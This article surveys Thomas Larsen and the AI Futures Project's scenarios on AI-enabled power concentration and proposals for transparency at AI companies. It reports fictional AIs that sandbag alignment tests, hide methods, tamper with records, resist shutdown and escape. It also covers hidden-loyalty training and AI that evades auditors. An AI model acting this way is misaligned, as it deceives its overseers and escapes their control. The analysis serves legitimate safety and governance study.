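# Thomas Larsen on AI-Enabled Concentration of Power and the Oversight of AI Companies

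## Who is Thomas Larsen, and what does AI 2027 say about who would control AI?

Thomas Larsen is a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of how artificial intelligence (AI) could develop. In 2022 and 2023 he took part in MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety researchers. According to MATS's profile *Thomas Larsen*, he then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation.

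Larsen co-wrote both of his main works. *AI 2027* (2025) follows a fictional company as it builds AI that outperforms people at everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, was the lead author and wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander, Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Its successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), recommends an international deal to slow AI down. Larsen is the first of six listed authors, followed by Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo.

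In the short posts, comments and interviews under his own name, Larsen says little about who would hold power, so *AI 2027*'s argument about power should be attributed to its co-authors jointly. In an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026), he called the present course a "really scary status quo", but he was talking about speed and wanted development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. On a podcast episode, The Intelligence Horizon's *Thomas Larsen (AI 2027): We have to start preparing for AGI*, he explained why he doubts that anyone will deal with misaligned and misused AI in time. Misuse can include a grab for power, but it also includes much else. On the grant-making site Manifund, he expresses enthusiasm for work on transparency at leading AI developers. In a forum comment, he argued that a paper on testing AI models should have told companies to cancel a training run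 after alarming results, instead of advising them to delay or pause it.

### Two different dangers

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment means making an AI's goals match what some person or group intends. This definition leaves open who that person or group is, and the argument about power starts from that question.

If alignment fails, the danger is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and no human can stop them. Successful alignment removes that danger but leaves concentration of power, in which a very small group uses obedient AI systems to rule without effective checks. Alignment doesn't prevent this outcome and is closer to a precondition for it, since nobody can rule through machines that ignore orders.

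The two dangers share causes. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned AI seize power could also let the humans controlling AI do so. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* says that even if the companies align their systems, a tiny group or a single individual will for some months control the world's only army of superintelligences, and some of the options those systems offer will amount to taking over the world.

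### How ten people come to decide

*AI 2027* forecast in April 2025 that AI would take over AI research during 2027 and that superintelligence would follow by the end of that year. Its co-authors thought the pace could be up to five times slower or faster. In *AI 2040*, from July 2026, the AI Futures Project authors write that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within the next 1 to 10 years.

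The company in the story is OpenBrain, a stand-in for whichever American firm is ahead. Its competitors trail by three to nine months. OpenBrain uses its AI for AI research, hoping to start an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. In late 2026 the Department of Defense quietly begins contracting with the company for cyber work, data analysis and research.

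From early 2027 OpenBrain keeps its best model to itself. About 200 of its researchers, 50 government officials and a number of Chinese spies know what the model can do. The company keeps the White House informed because the executive branch is almost the only body that could still stop it. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to do so.

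By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and runs as 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the work. AI 2027 compares them to a company's board of directors, who nominally oversee people who know far more than they do.

Agent-4 is misaligned, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain finds evidence of the misalignment but no proof. When random noise is added to copies of Agent-4, they do better on some alignment tasks, which suggests the model had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. Worried researchers circulate a memo, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*, which is how the public first hears of Agent-4.

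The White House is already uneasy about OpenBrain's power, not just the AI's. It expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee, on which several government employees sit alongside OpenBrain's leaders. It also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when OpenBrain's employees protest.

The story splits into two endings at a decision by this committee. The concerned researchers want to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their votes would reverse the result. Congress has issued subpoenas by this point but has no vote. In their summary on the AI 2027 website, the co-authors note that the people making the choice stand to lose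 a lot of power if they slow the research.

If the committee carries on, humans lose control of the AI. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its interests, the successor talks its way into the government and the military, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In a footnote to this ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues borrow the term "Conditioners" from C. S. Lewis's essay *The Abolition of Man*, where it refers to a generation able to shape all later ones as it pleases. The Conditioners are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart in the race ending and, they write, the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending.

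### The slowdown ending

OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate. It then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, and the enlarged team asks isolated copies the same questions. The copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. It turns out that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read the inner workings of neural networks, and had hidden the method to use it on its successor. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in English that the staff can read, so it cannot plot for long without someone noticing.

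As a result, OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent. The President responds by merging the six American AI projects into one. The President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to effectively close the AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell it most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI-relevant computing power from 20% to 50%. The rival chief executives accept the merger because they get a place in the combined project.

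The people running OpenBrain know how powerful their AI is. The company's model specification, or Spec, sets out how the AI should behave but is vague about whom it should obey, though it seems to imply a chain of command that ends with company leadership. A few of the leaders fantasise about taking over the world, though they don't think of it in those terms. An executive might reason that the President will soon demand the AIs' personal loyalty, so it would be safer to move first. The President might reason that nobody voted for the chief executive. AI 2027 describes one way a takeover could happen, in which a handful of executives and security staff secretly train the AI to be loyal to them. The AI still claims to obey the company and the government while it works for the plotters.

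Nobody tries it, mostly for practical reasons. Some of the people who could act have moral scruples. Others don't, but they worry that their accomplices would lose their nerve or that the AI would turn on them, and they would rather not deceive the alignment team, which is working to save their lives. A hidden loyalty would also be hard to conceal, because the readable reasoning that exposes a misaligned AI would expose it too. The would-be plotters decide to wait and see.

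Meanwhile the committee turns the arrangement into rules:

- The committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President.
- Changing the Spec requires sign-off from the full committee.
- An order that the committee has formally approved outranks an order from any one project leader.
- The AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
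- Every member can read the logs of everyone's interactions with the models, consumers excepted, with help from staff and AI assistants. This is meant to stop members from getting superintelligent help in plotting against each other.

These rules protect the members from one another. None of them gives a legislator, a judge or a voter any say.

The researchers train many models, read their reasoning to see where it departs from the Spec, and adjust the training until they get Safer-2, which actually holds the goals the Spec describes. Safer-2 helps build Safer-3, which designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, in April 2028. Because the committee controls the Spec and sits at the top of the chain of command, an AI that faithfully follows the Spec also follows the committee. One restraint has weakened, though, because humans now rely on other AIs to find hidden loyalties just when one would be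 most valuable. People can no longer read Safer-3's reasoning directly and depend on Safer-2 to do it, and AIs wrote most of the tests that Safer-4 passes.

### What the committee does with its position

The clearest test is the 2028 election, in which the Vice President is running and Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Some committee members argue that the sitting government should be free to ask it which policies people want. Others reply that rival candidates could make the same argument. The members support different candidates, and shared logs prevent any of them from getting advice secretly. They give both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might otherwise blow the whistle, and the Vice President wins.

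In May 2028 the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4, which has secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI. When voters ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, he alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress in charge, but the Vice President says Congress would be too slow. The committee discusses with Safer-3 whether the Spec could balance everyone's interests, who "everyone" is, and whether there should be safeguards against the committee itself, but it mostly avoids answering these questions.

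Life is then pleasant for most people. Poverty disappears, cures arrive, and everyone has a superintelligent adviser on their phone that is honest except on certain topics. The government also runs a superintelligent surveillance system, but mostly uses it only against real crime. Even the richest tycoon ranks below the small group that controls the AIs.

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not think this can last. In an appendix on who rules the future, they argue that people would eventually see how much power the committee has and demand it back. The committee would then have to give it up or use its AI to subvert democracy. They find both outcomes plausible. Members who want power spread widely could alert Congress, which could still matter while the committee is split because the AIs would not all be working for one side. But some powerful people have no moral qualms, and some have committed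 crimes that a superintelligent investigator would uncover if they lost their position. The AI might also offer them a nonviolent way to rule permanently with very little risk. Kokotajlo and colleagues suspect that the real struggle would be over in 2028, before outsiders knew about it.

The AI Futures Project has described this ending in different ways. The summary on the AI 2027 website calls it a committee "takeover" and adds that the committee, thankfully, uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. In *AI 2040*, the group goes further and recalls having predicted either extinction or irreversible concentration of power. The appendix is more careful. In all three versions, the committee could keep power if it chose to, and that seems the firmer claim.

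### Why the authors do not recommend it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending of AI 2027 first, as the course of events that seemed most plausible to them. For the ending in which humanity survives, they went back to the committee's vote and asked what would most likely leave humans in control from there, with the misalignment and the concentration of power already in place. They say in two appendices that this second ending is not a plan they recommend. They endorse slowing down over racing, but few of the other choices in that branch. They also think it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and depends on luck and on virtuous people winning power struggles. They wrote it partly to provoke OpenAI, Anthropic and others, who they write seem to be aiming for something like this ending, and they invite them to publish a scenario of their own.

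Two of the eight takeaways in the AI 2027 summary concern power. One is that an actor with total control over superintelligent AIs could seize total power, and could then keep it without having to follow the law or listen to the public or even former allies. This claim is about what such an actor could do, and the slowdown ending illustrates it with a committee that could seize power but mostly holds back.

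The other takeaway is that the public will likely be unaware of the best AI capabilities as superintelligence approaches, leaving a small group of company leaders and officials to make pivotal decisions with little oversight. This could happen without a conspiracy. The co-authors write that the public was already months behind the companies' internal models in 2025, and that once AI does the research, a delay of a few months will hide a much larger jump in capability.

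## How could control of AI give a small group lasting power?

The committee in AI 2027 could rule the world because the plot gives it a large lead, obedient machines and a public that knows very little. Outside the story, the argument has five premises:

1. One AI project gets far ahead of the rest.
2. Its AIs obey the people who train them.
3. AIs replace the soldiers, officials and employees whose refusal limits rulers today.
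4. Outsiders don't know what the best AIs can do.
5. Obedient AIs let the rulers stay in power without the public or their former allies.

### From a lead to lasting power

Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the top companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have stayed within a few months of each other for a couple of years. But a lead can become more dangerous without getting longer. If AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would contain as much progress as two and a half years did before. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI catches up with human researchers would soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. This depends on how fast the feedback loop runs. 80,000 Hours points out that an intelligence explosion might never start, or might end quickly and let other companies catch up.

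Obedience here means only that alignment has worked for somebody. It is the premise the AI Futures Project itself doubts most.

The argument depends most on AI replacing people. A soldier can refuse to fire, an official can stall and an engineer can call a journalist, so anyone attempting something big needs many people to cooperate. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders have to convince workforces like these that the work is at least acceptable, but they would not have to convince an AI workforce. The would-be plotters in AI 2027 worried that their accomplices would lose their nerve, but they would need no accomplices if they had enough obedient AIs.

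Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more and pay more tax. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue instead, that reason would disappear. Elections might continue, but AI could change things so fast between them that voting would have little effect.

Secrecy deprives people of time to object. Cotra thinks a company that keeps its best AI to itself, not even selling it to the government, could plausibly develop weapons that threaten the US military.

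The claim that such power would last has the least evidence behind it, because no ruler has ever had an AI workforce. Dictators today depend on generals and police chiefs who can turn on them. A ruler whose army and police were obedient AIs would not have that problem, and could also use them to watch for new rivals. 80,000 Hours therefore expects extreme concentration of power to reinforce itself once it exists.

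In the introduction to AI 2040, Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project warn of a tiny group that briefly controls the world's "only army of superintelligences". In their account, nobody has to start out planning a coup, because the AI itself offers options that amount to one.

In the same introduction, the authors say they don't expect whoever wins the race to have much of a lead, which seems to conflict with the previous claim. The two can both be true only if a lead of just months can still be a huge lead in capability, as Cotra argues. The authors also guess that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger and carry on anyway, perhaps because they see themselves as a lesser evil than their rivals.

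### Three routes to power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, identifies three conditions that would help a small group seize power. An institution's leaders could have AIs that are loyal only to them, someone could give AIs a hidden loyalty, or a few people could have exclusive access to the capabilities that a coup requires. These conditions can occur together. The public would see very different things depending on how the group seized power.

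An open seizure of power would be the most visible route. 80,000 Hours describes a military coup in which AI systems replace soldiers. A government might train its military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law, or someone with a large advantage in hacking might take over or disable many systems at once. The force could be small. In several past coups, a few battalions were enough because the plotters persuaded the rest of the army to stay out.

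One reason to doubt this route is that mature democracies almost never have coups. Another is that armed forces have strong reasons to be careful about weapons that could turn on their own government, though 80,000 Hours worries that rivalry between great powers could rush them into adopting such weapons. Even a successful coup would leave the plotters short of controlling the future, since no single government makes all the world's important decisions.

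Hidden loyalties need no visible coup. Alex Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, wrote a variation on AI 2027 about this route while working with the AI Futures Project through MATS. It rests on four assumptions:

- Developers can give AIs the goals they want.
- Checking what goals an AI has is harder, so nobody catches the plot.
- One company in one country has a commanding lead.
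- The head of that company wants power and takes the chance when it comes.

In the scenario, in the summer of 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to realize soon how important AI is and push him aside. He wants a good future for humanity and also likes being in charge, and for both reasons he has the company's next models secretly trained to serve him while they appear to follow the Spec. An AI that never refuses his requests helps him do this. He puts off deciding what to use the new models for.

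The government steps in a few months later, with an Oversight Committee like the one in AI 2027, and removes the executive's special privileges. By then it makes no difference, because each model passes the loyalty on to its successor. The President merges the rival projects into OpenBrain. The rivals' chief executives are suspicious and get permission to examine OpenBrain's AI with their own, but it is too capable for their weaker systems to assess, and the tests find nothing wrong.

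The AI spreads through the economy, the government and the military. It gives everyone good advice, but slightly better advice to the executive and his allies. A politician close to the executive wins the 2028 election. The executive ends up governing like a shogun, behind a president who keeps the title, while most people enjoy peace and new medicines.

Kastner acknowledges the weak point, which is that the first two assumptions are in tension. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, the executive can't either. An AI loyal to him would look the same from outside as one using him until it no longer needed him. Kastner suggests this might deter people from trying. He also thinks a government that took the problem seriously could prevent such a plot, and more easily than it could prevent misalignment, starting with more openness about what happens inside the companies.

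One reader of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtle manipulation could achieve so much. The reader guessed, with low confidence, that it would raise the odds of the executive becoming dictator at most tenfold. If the chance without hidden loyalties were one in a thousand, it would rise to about one in a hundred. This is a fair criticism of the quiet ending, which relies on speeches, social media and well-timed advice. It applies less to the rest of the story, because Kastner's executive also has hidden control over the military's autonomous weapons but doesn't need to use it.

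The last route is gradual influence, which may never include a moment when anyone takes power. Rose Hadshar of Forethought described on the 80,000 Hours podcast how a handful of people could come to control the political decisions that matter by shaping what others read and believe. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours problem profile on extreme power concentration includes a made-up example. A company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats on a council that runs all American AI development, and the company also supplies the council's AI advisers.

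In this example, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue by 2032. The President proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's models forecast economic collapse and a Chinese victory if the merger fails, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their chatbots about the merger hear a persuasive case for it, usually from a chatbot made by one of the merging companies. By 2035 the executives could take over the council by force, but they don't need to because they already get the decisions they want.

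AI can also work against rulers. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that AI has become a crucial tool of repression but also helps activists organise and makes it much harder for autocrats to hide corruption. This is a good objection to the gradual route if people can get capable AI from someone other than those they are investigating, which they mostly can't in Hadshar's example.

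### How likely is it?

In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter published *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), which gives roughly a 23% probability that a group of at most 24 people will come to control humanity's future. The estimate takes for granted that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves alignment, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. If there were only an even chance of both, the figure for the same routes would be about 12%.

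Routes that involve only an AI company's leader account for about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total. Most of the rest involves a head of government. Company leaders matter there too, because one of the two largest routes is a partnership between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company.

The company-only share is small because a company would first have to get past its own government. According to nonplus, the government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. That it has the means is hard to dispute, since in AI 2027 the President uses a single existing law to dismantle five companies' AI projects. It is much less certain that the government can see the company becoming too powerful, because this contradicts the premise that outsiders don't know what the best AI can do. In Kastner's account, the government also has the means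 and acts, but it is looking for the wrong thing.

In a comment on Cotra's essay *Could a company overpower nations?*, a reader who posts as Linch made a related objection. Linch thinks the government is much more likely to nationalise AI companies, wholly or in part, than to be overpowered by one, and that it would then have a great deal of control over what the AIs are trained to value. Nationalisation would stop the company, but a small group could still use AI to gain lasting power, which is why the estimates give so much weight to heads of government.

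These numbers are all estimates. The author describes the ranges as wide and says the totals combine gut estimates with a simple model that is also based on gut estimates. Kastner reports that the AI Futures Project team guessed there is a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided AI doesn't take over first. Forethought's 8% falls inside that range, but the two estimates aren't quite comparable, since Forethought counts any group of up to 24 people.

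These sources are not independent either, because Kastner drew heavily on Forethought's 2025 report and thanked all three of its authors for feedback, and one of them, Hadshar, wrote the 80,000 Hours profile. Any agreement among the sources comes partly from the same few people talking to each other.

Still, the concern has spread beyond the AI Futures Project. 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, though it stresses how uncertain the size of the problem is. It knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk, and advises most readers to keep the problem in mind instead of working on it directly, partly because a badly executed plan could backfire. The concern is also older than AI 2027. Kastner quotes an email, made public in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned against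 giving the company a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

### What if several companies are level?

Kastner lists a commanding lead among the assumptions because a group with close rivals would find it harder to act alone against the government and everyone else. If the race stays as close as it is now, the version of the argument in which one company takes over looks much weaker.

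The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, begin 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain. When evidence against OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, comes out, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's AI to test each other. Agent-4 tampers with its own records and casts suspicion on its rival, so the results are ambiguous, but the White House decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and has it shut down. Having a close competitor helps because it provides a second AI that can do the testing, and the country still has another system after switching off its best one.

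But the competition doesn't last. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris in October. Agent-4 has meanwhile let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and China pulls ahead. In November the President forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to Elaris and creates an Oversight Committee. Three leading companies have become one in less than a year, and a small committee is in charge again. Agent-4 releases itself on the internet and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries.

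For this story, the AI Futures Project made two main changes to AI 2027: the rivals are closer, and Agent-4 fights back when threatened with shutdown. It also made alignment slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent. Because these changes were made together, it isn't possible to tell how much of the outcome comes from the competition. The story also doesn't show what several companies with obedient AIs would do to each other, because Agent-4 is misaligned.

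It does show how a tight race could plausibly end in a single project, if the government merged the competing ones. The objection therefore weakens the case against a lone chief executive much more than the case against a small group that includes officials. Cotra's point about short leads also makes the present closeness of the race less reassuring, but only if AI speeds up research as sharply as she thinks it might.

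### What if the AI does not obey?

Larsen and his AI Futures Project co-authors raise this objection themselves. They do not expect humans to keep effective control of their AIs as the AIs become superintelligent if the race continues. Their passage about a tiny group with an army of superintelligences begins with "even if" and describes what would go wrong if the companies somehow did keep control. Kastner also thinks the assumption that developers can align their AIs might very well be false.

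If they are right, nobody rules, and the chance of a human dictatorship falls by as much as the chance of successful alignment does. Forethought's 23% figure assumes alignment, so it doesn't address this objection. But the objection doesn't refute the argument, which is about what happens when AI obeys. It also isn't a reason to hand the lead to one project in secret, because a small group that wrongly believed its AI was loyal would act the same way as a group that was right, and would discover its mistake too late.

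The difficulty of alignment also affects who could take power. If solving it requires a government-organised slowdown, Kastner expects a takeover by a chief executive to become less likely, because officials would already be overseeing the company from inside. Those officials would then be among the people with the best opportunity to take power.

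## Would open research and many competing companies prevent it?

A small group could use AI to take power most easily if it had a long lead and outsiders didn't know what its AI could do. Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project want to remove both advantages by requiring frontier AI companies to make nearly all of their research public. They call this rule total research transparency. It is part of Plan A, the US–China deal that AI 2040 recommends, and a supplement called the Transparency Plan gives the details.

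In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that the main thing to avoid is an AI monopoly, so several companies in several countries should have AI of roughly equal ability. That alone might not be enough, because a dozen chief executives and three presidents could still rule together as an oligarchy. Openness would help everyone who doesn't command vast numbers of AIs keep watch on those who do.

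### What companies would publish

Companies would publish their algorithms, code, documentation, experiments and records of training runs. They would keep secret a significant part of the training data and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model and train it to stop refusing requests.

The plan separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run approved models for customers. Any request can go in, but only verified model output can come out, so the weights stay inside. Research data centres hold the training runs and experiments, which the public could look into. Tech companies would still own them and would share campuses, while US and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices check that each company logs what it does.

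The logs go into two internal databases. One holds the weights, some datasets and some training settings, and no human, including the company's own researchers, may look at it directly. The other holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the AIs' written reasoning. Anyone can request material from the second database, but only about one megabyte per second can leave the campus. People bid for that capacity at auction, and whatever they take out also goes into a free public database. The limit is meant to make stealing weights slow, since a five-terabyte file would take up the whole channel for about two months.

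Outsiders could also buy computing time inside the research data centres, with the same access as the companies' own researchers. They could run experiments on half-trained models, monitor a training run, or have an AI search the logs and write a report.

For ordinary uses such as chatbots, law and medicine, the provider could keep no record of customers' conversations. It would have to log riskier work, such as building robots or research relevant to engineered pandemics. However, only models behind the frontier would qualify for the full privacy guarantee, and safety researchers would see some of the other conversations.

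The pseudonymous critic 1a3orn called these guarantees thin. 1a3orn said the plan guarantees full privacy for computing power equal to 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip), but not for up to 100 billion, a million times as much. The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share, and that the alternatives, except a complete shutdown, would lead to worse surveillance. The group therefore seems willing to compromise on the low limit.

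### How this would limit power

Secret training makes hidden loyalties possible. Under the plan, US and Chinese monitors would track and publish every step of an AI's training, so a company that lied about its AI's goals would leave a record. A government would too, unless the two governments agreed to hide something together. Kokotajlo compares this disclosure to the ingredients label on food. If researchers found that Anthropic's model Claude favours Anthropic, anyone could check how the company trained it and judge whether the bias was deliberate.

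The AI Futures Project writes that total transparency "basically kills this threat", which seems too strong. When the group defended Plan A against Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, it argued that training code and data are far easier to audit than weights. A reader disagreed, because researchers have more tools for examining weights. A member of the group then conceded that most of the training data would be in the closed database, where only AIs could audit it fully. Someone who hid a loyalty in the data would therefore need to fool the AI auditors, as happens in Kastner's scenario. Outsiders could at least experiment on the model themselves, which they can't do in that scenario.

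Openness would also help other companies catch up, because a leading company's main advantage at present is its secret algorithms. If everyone had these algorithms, and the deal also slowed progress, more companies in more countries would reach the frontier. They would then have to compete for customers, partly by giving users firmer control over their AI. If one government used AI to feed its citizens propaganda, those citizens might be able to ask a foreign AI instead. But a country with far more computing power could stay ahead using the same algorithms as everyone else, which is one reason Plan A regulates computing power as well.

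Anyone can already choose to subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude, but the AI Futures Project thinks such access gives users little power. The AI can refuse a task or quietly do it badly. The company can train a hidden agenda into the AI, as the group says xAI and Google appear to have done on occasion, and a government can secretly order a company to do the same. Most importantly, the company or the government controls the machines, and either could change whom the AI obeys during a crisis, when users most need it to work for them.

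### Who could check the companies and the regulators?

The group's first reason for openness is that governments and companies would make better decisions, and its second is preventing abuses of power. Today, an official who wants to know whether a new training method is dangerous has to ask people at the company that invented it, because nobody else has the latest information. Letting rival companies audit one another would help, since each would be glad to expose a competitor's recklessness, but all of them would still be biased against rules for the whole industry. If the evidence were public, academics and nonprofits could examine it too.

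Courts and legislators would benefit in the same way. Suppose a company complains that a regulator is punishing it for political reasons. A judge who could see how the company trained its AI, and how the regulator had treated its competitors, would be much more likely to be able to tell whether the regulator was corrupt or responding sensibly to a real danger.

Outsiders now see little of what happens inside AI companies. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced this while helping to run a months-long study of the risk that AI companies could lose control of their systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. METR had to justify in advance every piece of information it wanted to publish. It could ask about dangers it already suspected, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared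 the study to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, the companies could redact whatever they chose, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss the material.

Cotra thinks total research transparency would solve this. Outsiders wouldn't need to know beforehand which facts would matter, and they could see for themselves whether a company was following a rule. Cotra also thinks it would make it much harder to insert hidden loyalties into the AI that governments and militaries may come to depend on. But Cotra expects the world to settle for a more limited system built on outside auditors, because full openness would wipe out some of the world's most valuable intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China.

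### Four ways to handle AI research

The Transparency Plan compares total openness with three alternatives. The percentages are the group's guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak.

| Option | What people outside can see | New AI training? | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, almost immediately | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, with some parts removed | Yes | 47% |
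| Algorithmic security | Very little, because researchers and auditors must stay on site | Yes | 14% |
| Halt to large-scale research | Checks that nobody is doing any | No | No new algorithms to leak |

Filtered transparency leaks so much because researchers go home and an algorithm is often simple enough to memorise, so a guarded building doesn't contain it for long. Algorithmic security addresses this by keeping researchers and auditors inside and cutting off their communication. The public would then have to trust a few auditors whom nobody outside could supervise, similar to the arrangement that makes the Oversight Committee in AI 2027 so powerful.

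Customers could still use advanced AI under the first three options. The AI Futures Project considers this access perhaps the most important kind of transparency, because people learn more from using a model than from reading someone's test results. The halt would stop new models altogether. AI 2040 includes a halt of about six months in 2029, before the full deal takes effect.

The group accepts the highest leak rate because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Its main protection against leaks is to have fewer new algorithms and let AI improve mostly through greater computing power, which is much easier to monitor. The figures are very rough, and the group says that it has no security experts and would welcome their forecasts. If the figures are roughly right, choosing total over filtered transparency raises the leak rate by only 20 percentage points, since almost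 half would leak anyway.

When a reader doubted that companies and states would ever accept full openness, Larsen answered that it was the best option and could happen if enough people pushed for it, but that Plan A doesn't depend on it. Kokotajlo would also be very happy with several independent auditors who could verify companies' answers themselves. But everyone would have to trust the auditors to be honest and competent, even though the companies and governments they check might be trying to corrupt them.

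### Could published research make things worse?

The most obvious danger of open research is that it would help people building AI in secret. In one branch of AI 2040, China runs a covert project that needs more than ten years to reach superintelligence. A reader asked why it would take so long when the project could read everyone else's methods and the open race had been about a year from the same goal. The AI Futures Project answered that the covert project would be short of chips. It has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. The covert project therefore has about half a percent of the computing power that open research has.

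This answer holds only while advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing power. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expected researchers to find an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and feared that under Plan A they would publish it. This reader instead wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances, impose criminal penalties for spreading it, and have Chinese officials work inside American labs and Americans inside Chinese ones.

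Another commenter in the thread pointed out that if such an algorithm appeared under those rules, both governments would have it, and each could run superintelligences without the other knowing. Restricting publication might allow more time to prevent extinction, the first reader's main concern, but it would give two governments exclusive access to the most powerful technology in the world. The AI Futures Project replied that limits on what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It was open to going further if the political will existed and someone could reduce the harm.

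A related worry is that newly published techniques might make models whose weights are already public dangerously capable, and nobody could recall them. The AI Futures Project has argued that publishing research is safer than publishing weights, because training a model from scratch takes far more computing power than removing the safeguards from a finished one. That doesn't fully answer the worry, since someone would only have to improve an existing model, not train a new one.

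Readers also questioned whether openness would slow the race. The AI Futures Project expects companies to lose interest in risky discoveries that they would have to share. Its example is "neuralese", AI reasoning in a form that people can't read. Each company has a reason to work on it today, because a competitor might do so first. If all research were open, no company would gain a lasting advantage from neuralese.

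But being first by a few months can still be worth a lot, and scientists like to publish. A participant in the AI Futures Project's thread said that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote AI 2040, found this persuasive on a podcast and agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would have to depend mostly on regulation. Another reader thought companies might shift to research that is useful only with their own private data or hardware, and would argue endlessly over what counts as research. If they did, some would keep a private lead even though the rules were working as written.

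In one participant's scenario, an Indian company publishes a paper that is too vague for anyone to reproduce, and its AI seems to get subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, and academics are also writing to it about bias in a European model and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time it acts, several other companies have copied the method. The participant doubted that governments could do more than halve the speed of progress this way. The scenario is only a story, but it shows that openness still depends on somebody noticing the important facts and having the authority to act on them.

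The AI Futures Project itself raises the possibility of "safety theatre", in which a company that must publish everything avoids testing its AI for bad behaviour because it couldn't hide an embarrassing result. Outside researchers who bought access to the AI could run many of those tests instead, if they could afford the computing time.

Openness is also hard to undo. A later government could close the data centres to outsiders, but people would still know what they had read. One reader warned that if the deal collapsed, dozens of labs might be able to build superintelligence instead of one or two. That would make a lone dictator less likely and loss of control more likely, so it matters a lot which danger is greater.

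### Would companies and governments accept it?

The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan. Companies would lose their secrets, and officials don't like showing a rival power how their country's best technology works. Kokotajlo agrees that companies won't follow the plan voluntarily, but thinks the American and Chinese governments could force them to. The co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%.

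China may find openness even harder. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the Chinese state is good at financing infrastructure and directing companies but poorly suited to independent audits or credible limits on what the Communist Party may do. This is a serious problem for the plan because the case for trusting published records depends on each country's monitors being free to report what they find.

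Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, didn't agree with everything in the plan but loved its push for transparency and for spreading AI widely. One employee's approval doesn't mean that a company would give up its secrets.

### Steps that need no treaty

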